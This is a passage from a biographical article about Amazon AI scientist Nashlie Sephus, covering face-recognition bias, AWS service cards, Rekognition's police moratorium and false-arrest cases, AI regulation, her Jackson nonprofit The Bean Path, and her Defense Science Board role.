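It is unclear whether Sephus helped build Clarify. Amazon Science names Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who also worked for Amazon, as a member of the team that built it, and does not mention her. Sephus says her group extended its method for testing face analysis to all of Amazon Web Services' AI products, but testing Amazon's own services does not imply that she worked on Clarify.

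### The CodeNewbie interview

In the second half of the CodeNewbie interview, a few months into the job, Sephus said her work combined machine learning with public relations and public policy, because Congress was taking an interest in face recognition and often used Amazon as an example. She was also using some machine learning models to examine others, for instance to find out why a program had labelled a woman as a man.

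The interviewer asked about a *New York Times* article on police cameras in Detroit that discussed the higher rate of false matches for African Americans. Sephus replied with an example from her talks. When she sat in front of a sunny window during a video call, the camera showed only a silhouette of her face, but it usually worked well for lighter-skinned colleagues. She concluded that companies need diverse design teams and thorough testing before release.

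The example shows that bias can arise before a program analyses the picture. A camera that adjusts to a bright window lets in less light, and a darker face loses detail first because it reflects less of that light. Buolamwini and Gebru also noted that standard camera settings often suit lighter skin better. But the example did not answer the question about Detroit, because a program can produce more false matches for one group even when the photographs are good.

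Sephus said bias could enter through the data, the algorithm, the testing or the people who label the pictures. She thought some press articles left out a lot about the technology, but she did not dismiss the criticism. She was sad that the industry had got so far without work like hers, and happy that there was so much room for improvement. She expected government to help solve the problem, alongside engineers and companies.

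### The police moratorium

Buolamwini had asked Congress in May 2019 to halt police use of face recognition and other face analysis until there were rules for it. Congress did not pass such a law. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face recognition for one year and said it hoped Congress would use the time to act. IBM left the business, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law. In May 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice.

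Under the moratorium, Amazon's service terms bar police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, but allow it in searches for missing people. The ban does not cover gender classification, the feature that Raji and Buolamwini had tested. In January 2024 a US Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for items such as weapons. Amazon appears to have kept the moratorium in its terms into 2025, but it is uncertain whether it still applied in late 2026.

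## Public advocacy, community work and recognition, 2018–2026

### Scientist and evangelist

After 2019, Sephus tested AI services for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and explained them to the public as a technology evangelist. Software companies give that title to employees who promote a technology by teaching people about it through talks and product demonstrations. Evangelists also bring customers' questions and complaints back to the engineers.

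Sephus's job titles are hard to put in order. *Dr. Nashlie H. Sephus*, an undated biography, calls her an applied science manager. It must describe a time before October 2024, when she told ACM ByteCast that she no longer managed people. *Amazon scientist Dr. Nashlie Sephus focuses on ensuring accuracy in machine learning*, from Amazon Science, calls her an applied scientist, and in about 2021 WorkingNation called her both an applied scientist and a tech evangelist. Her own slides listed her as "Principal Tech Evangelist" in 2022, and a Defense Science Board biography listed her as "Principal Applied Scientist" in 2023. The evangelist and scientist roles probably overlapped, since ByteCast's host introduced her as an evangelist and moments later she described herself as a principal AI scientist.

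It is uncertain whether she still worked at Amazon in late 2026. The ByteCast interview is the last firmly dated evidence that she did. An undated profile on the PIN Georgia website, still online in August 2026, calls her "Principal AI/ML Evangelist for Amazon AI". In July 2026, *Bean Path*, a page by Praxis, an organisation that supports Christian entrepreneurs, mentioned only her nonprofit in Jackson. Praxis had used the same text in July 2024, when she was certainly at Amazon, so the omission is not evidence that she had left.

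As an evangelist for responsible AI, Sephus has to describe the technology's faults to people her employer, AWS, would like as customers. Her slides for the United Nations' AI for Good programme, *Responsible AI in Practice* (Sephus, 2022), quoted headlines about San Francisco's ban on face recognition and about programs that cannot identify trans and non-binary people. They also listed well-known AWS customers and presented AWS products for labelling data and detecting bias.

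### How AI differs from ordinary software

In her public advocacy, Sephus starts from three differences between ordinary software and machine learning. Programmers specify ordinary software in words, such as a rule that a payroll program must deduct tax at a certain rate, whereas engineers specify a model with datasets. Buyers of ordinary software do not expect to test it, but buyers of a model should expect to, because their data may differ from the developer's. A new release of ordinary software should do at least as well as the old one on every input, while a new model only has to do so overall.

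A model's overall error rate can fall while its error rate for a smaller group rises. Suppose a model makes 36 errors on 900 people from one group and 4 errors on 100 people from another, an error rate of 4 per cent for each. The next version makes 18 errors on the first group and 10 on the second. The total has fallen from 40 to 28, so the developer can call it an improvement, but the smaller group's error rate has risen to 10 per cent.

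Her contrast is slightly overstated, since updates to ordinary software also break things. But programmers treat these failures as mistakes and can usually trace them to a particular change in the code. Retraining a model changes many of its internal numbers at once, and the model often does worse on some cases as it improves on others.

A model can also get worse when nobody has changed it. Sephus calls this model drift, which happens when conditions change and no longer resemble those in which developers tested the model. A face matching system tested in summer may do worse in winter, when people wear hats and scarves. If one group covers more of the face than another, the system develops a bias it did not have at launch.

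She concludes that governance has to cover every stage, from the first idea through data cleaning, training and testing to each later version. One person who ignores the agreed practices early on can spoil all the later work. Generative AI adds more to govern because companies now combine a language model with filters, guardrails, other models and agents. She wants each component to have its own practices. She also listed newer checks, such as whether a model's statements are true and whether it reproduces copyrighted material. She did not discuss catastrophic risks from AI in the slides or the interview.

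ByteCast's host asked Sephus what would stop a company from rushing this work to get a product out. She replied that everyone has to commit to doing their part. But a manager with a deadline can still skip a test if nobody outside the team has the power to delay the release. Her slides give more practical advice for teams short of time, money, staff and data, which is to test first for the problems that matter most in the setting where customers will use the product.

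She also acknowledges that the aims of responsible AI can conflict. To protect privacy, for example, a company might replace exact ages with ten-year bands, which makes it harder to explain why a model treated a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old differently. Publishing more about how a model works can help attackers. She thinks equal error rates for every group are very difficult to achieve. On ByteCast she said it is often fine to have biases "as long as you're transparent about it" and the bias is not "unwanted".

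### Service cards

AWS provides this kind of transparency mainly through service cards. It introduced them that November with three cards, covering face matching, reading identity documents and transcribing American English (AWS, 2022). Each card explains what a service is for, where it does not work well, how AWS designed it and how customers should use it. Sephus compares service cards to model cards, the wider industry's name for similar documents.

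AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, the card for the October 2024 version, describes a program that finds the face in each of two pictures, crops the head and turns it upright. Like other recognition programs, it then compares the faces as lists of numbers, and it gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. The customer, not Rekognition, decides whether the pictures show the same person, either by treating any score above a chosen threshold as a match or by having an employee judge. AWS suggests thresholds such as 95 for checking identities and 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos, where faces appear at odd angles and a mistake does little harm.

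The card's main test results come from iBeta, an outside laboratory. iBeta divided the people in its pictures into six groups by skin tone and gender and set the threshold at 95. In the worst-scoring group on each measure, Rekognition correctly matched 99.97185 per cent of pairs of the same person, missing about 28 in 100,000, and correctly rejected 99.99988 per cent of pairs of different people, wrongly matching about 1.2 in a million.

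The risk of a false match grows with the number of faces searched. A rate of 1.2 in a million is very low for a phone that compares its user with one stored face. In a collection of a million people, if every comparison carried the same independent risk, a search for someone not in the collection would produce 1.2 false matches on average, with about a 70 per cent chance of at least one (1 − e^−1.2). AWS therefore warns that larger collections need more care. The customer can raise the threshold, but will then miss more genuine matches.

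AWS publishes only the lowest rates, without each group's result or the number of pairs. The lowest match rate means that the groups' match rates differ by less than 0.03 percentage points. The relative gap could still be large. For example, Rekognition might fail to match 28 in 100,000 genuine pairs in one group and 2 in another. The card also doesn't give results at a threshold of 80 or by hair length, which Sephus's team had blamed for the gap in gender classification.

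iBeta also used sharp, well-lit pictures with nothing covering the face. AWS explains that an office door with a poor camera will have different error rates from a phone, even if both customers use Rekognition perfectly. It therefore tells customers to run tests on their own pictures, as Sephus does, and to repeat them periodically.

Cards can also become outdated. In July 2026, AWS's card for Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness, a service that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, still described a release from November 2023. Customers cannot tell from the card whether the service has changed since then.

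### Who benefits from disclosure

A service card is useful to a careful customer. A bank can see that Rekognition did well on passport-style pictures, choose a high threshold and ask for better lighting, or decide not to buy. Disclosure is less useful to the people whose faces the bank checks, because they do not choose the supplier and may never see the card. AWS says only that customers "should consider disclosing" their use of face recognition to the people it affects, where appropriate.

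Sephus's experience as an intern at Delphi illustrates the difference. If the car radio had come with a card disclosing that it misrecognized southern accents, a southern driver could have bought another car, but Sephus still could not have dialled her mother by voice. A driver can use the keypad instead, whereas someone whom a face recognition system mistakes for a criminal has no such option.

St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after face recognition software picked him out from a surveillance picture. ID Tech Wire's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026) reports that the picture was grainy, the suspect wore a mask, and Gatlin spent about two years in jail. The Kansas City Defender's *St. Louis Police Authoritarian AI Program Leads to Innocent Black Man Caged* puts his time in jail at 17 months. Prosecutors eventually dropped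 the case. Gatlin has now added AWS to his lawsuit, alleging that Rekognition misidentified him and that the company is liable for a faulty product. AWS answers that its terms prohibit police from using the service in criminal investigations.

The picture as described did not meet the card's standards, because AWS does not support faces that are largely covered or too blurry for a human to recognise. But such a warning protects a suspect only if the police read and obey it. If the court accepts AWS's defence, the written limits will have protected the company without helping Gatlin.

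More equal error rates would not be enough either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that most known wrongful arrests have involved people who are not white. But it also describes a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home because she could not pay her bills. A person in her position needs investigators who check the match against other evidence, and a quick way to challenge it. AWS recommends human review, "where appropriate", for decisions that affect people's rights, but leaves it to the customer.

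Sephus's condition that bias must not be "unwanted" might cover some of these cases, but she does not say who decides which bias is unwanted. A seller may accept a weakness that its customers would not, and customers may accept one that the people they screen would not. Transcription software that works only for American English is a fairly easy case, as long as nobody relies on it for other kinds of English, such as a Scottish witness's testimony.

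Another weakness is that the seller controls the testing. An outside laboratory produced the Rekognition results, which makes them more credible than a figure from AWS's own staff, but AWS still decides which results appear on the card. An audit that Amazon had neither commissioned nor welcomed exposed the gender classification errors in 2019. Sephus does not address this conflict of interest directly. She does credit "Gender Shades" and its authors with much of the industry's interest in responsible AI, and she points out that her team includes professors who also hold university posts and that AWS publishes research. She also wants government to help enforce good practice.

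### Regulation like appliances

Sephus said on ByteCast that consumers, policymakers and companies should work out how to regulate AI "like appliances". She wanted the rules to cover startups as well as large companies, since some startups will grow large. She did not go into detail, but the comparison suggests more than a service card, which is closer to an appliance's instruction booklet. In the United States, an independent laboratory usually tests a toaster against a published safety standard before shops sell it, and a federal agency can seek a recall if it proves dangerous.

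The comparison fits AI imperfectly, for reasons Sephus gives. A toaster works much the same way in every kitchen, so one test before sale reveals a lot. But a model's results depend on the customer's data, the version and the setting, so a regulator would have to require new tests after each update and during use.

In her slides, Sephus suggests regulating AI by risk, because a bad music recommendation does less harm than a mistake by a self-driving car. She adds that AWS works on such rules with the standards body ISO, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and governments that ask for its help. This approach makes sense for Rekognition, since the same program can sort holiday pictures or control access to a building. But it would put much of the duty on the customer, who chooses the use, while appliance rules fall mainly on the manufacturer. A workable law would probably need to require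 AWS to run standard tests and be honest about the service's limits, and require customers who use the service to judge people to run further tests, provide human review and allow appeals.

### The Bean Path

Sephus had meanwhile started a nonprofit, The Bean Path, in Jackson. It dates its founding to October 2018, and Visit Jackson's *Planting Seeds* gives 8 October as its anniversary. The name comes partly from Java programming, where a bean is a small reusable component. Sephus, who gardens, also liked the idea of a seed.

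She has given two accounts of how she came to start it. On ByteCast, she said she realised she could keep a corporate job and build something else alongside it when an Amazon colleague mentioned over lunch that he owned two shopping malls in India. Face2Face Africa instead traces the idea to her internship at Delphi, where she saw members of her team lose their jobs and decided to be her own boss. Both may be true, but the first explains the timing better, since the internship was about ten years earlier.

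The Bean Path began with free technical help in Jackson's public libraries. Sephus remembers people queuing at the doors, from grandmothers to children who wanted to see what an engineer looked like. The organization also taught coding and gave grants to schools, and by about 2021 it claimed to have helped more than 400 businesses and individuals. Sephus told WorkingNation that she wanted to stop educated people from leaving Mississippi for lack of opportunities. She overstated the state's poverty on ByteCast, saying that most of its people live below the poverty line, when the official figure is closer to one in five.

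Her search for an office led her to begin buying property in a run-down part of downtown Jackson in 2020, initially about 12 acres. She planned to build a $25 million technology district there. UrbanFaith's *Black Techie Disrupts Downtown Jackson, MS, with Her New Tech Hub Plans* describes seven buildings, two of which The Bean Path would run for classes, arts and events. The others would hold homes, offices and restaurants. Livability's *Coming Soon* also lists an electronics lab and a grocery store in the plans.

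The site has since grown to eight buildings on over 21 acres, according to Praxis in July 2024, or 22 acres, according to Sephus that October. She had renovated two of the buildings by then. One, on Gallatin Street, contains The Bean Path's headquarters and a makerspace, a shared workshop with 3D printers, laser cutters and sewing machines. She calls the makerspace the first in downtown Jackson. The other is the Bean Barn, a 17,000-square-foot event hall. It already had that name when she bought it, because a previous owner processed soybeans and cotton there.

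Progress has been slower than she hoped. She told The Star-Herald, probably in early 2023, that she wanted to open a food hall and event centre in the barns that year. The Bean Path then had four full-time and eight part-time employees, 20 contractors and hundreds of volunteers. In October 2024 she was still preparing to bring food trucks, yoga and skating lessons to the Bean Barn. Our Mississippi Home's *Dr. Nashlie Sephus Is Building a Tech Hub of Opportunity in Jackson*, published no later than November 2024, lists the apartments, restaurants and grocery store as future plans. The supporters it names include the Kellogg and Rockefeller foundations, Microsoft, the City of Jackson and Amazon, Sephus's employer.

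It is unclear what else had opened by 2026. In July of that year, Praxis still described the eight buildings as "being transformed", but it had used the same wording two years earlier. It is also unclear how much of the $25 million Sephus has raised.

### Awards and the Defense Science Board

ByteCast's host credited Sephus with the Ada Lovelace Award for 2019 but did not name the organisation that gave it. Several bodies give awards named after Lovelace, a nineteenth-century mathematician, so it is hard to tell from the name what this one recognised. Sephus has also spoken at TEDxJackson, a locally organised event licensed by TED. In 2024 she received an honour at the Black Engineer of the Year Awards (BEYA), which recognise achievement in science and engineering.

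Sephus's most prominent public post was on the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advised the Pentagon on science and technology. Her 2023 biography lists her as a "Parent Board Member", meaning she sat on the main board, not just on one of its temporary task forces.

That post has almost certainly ended. In April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the dismissal of the Pentagon's advisory committee members, with exceptions for people the department needed for national security, according to the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025). Raw Story's *'Bold changes'*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, lists the Defense Science Board among the affected panels. In January 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, announced in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*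 (2026) that the board would merge with another panel. Sephus was not among the new board's 33 members when the department published their names in May 2026.
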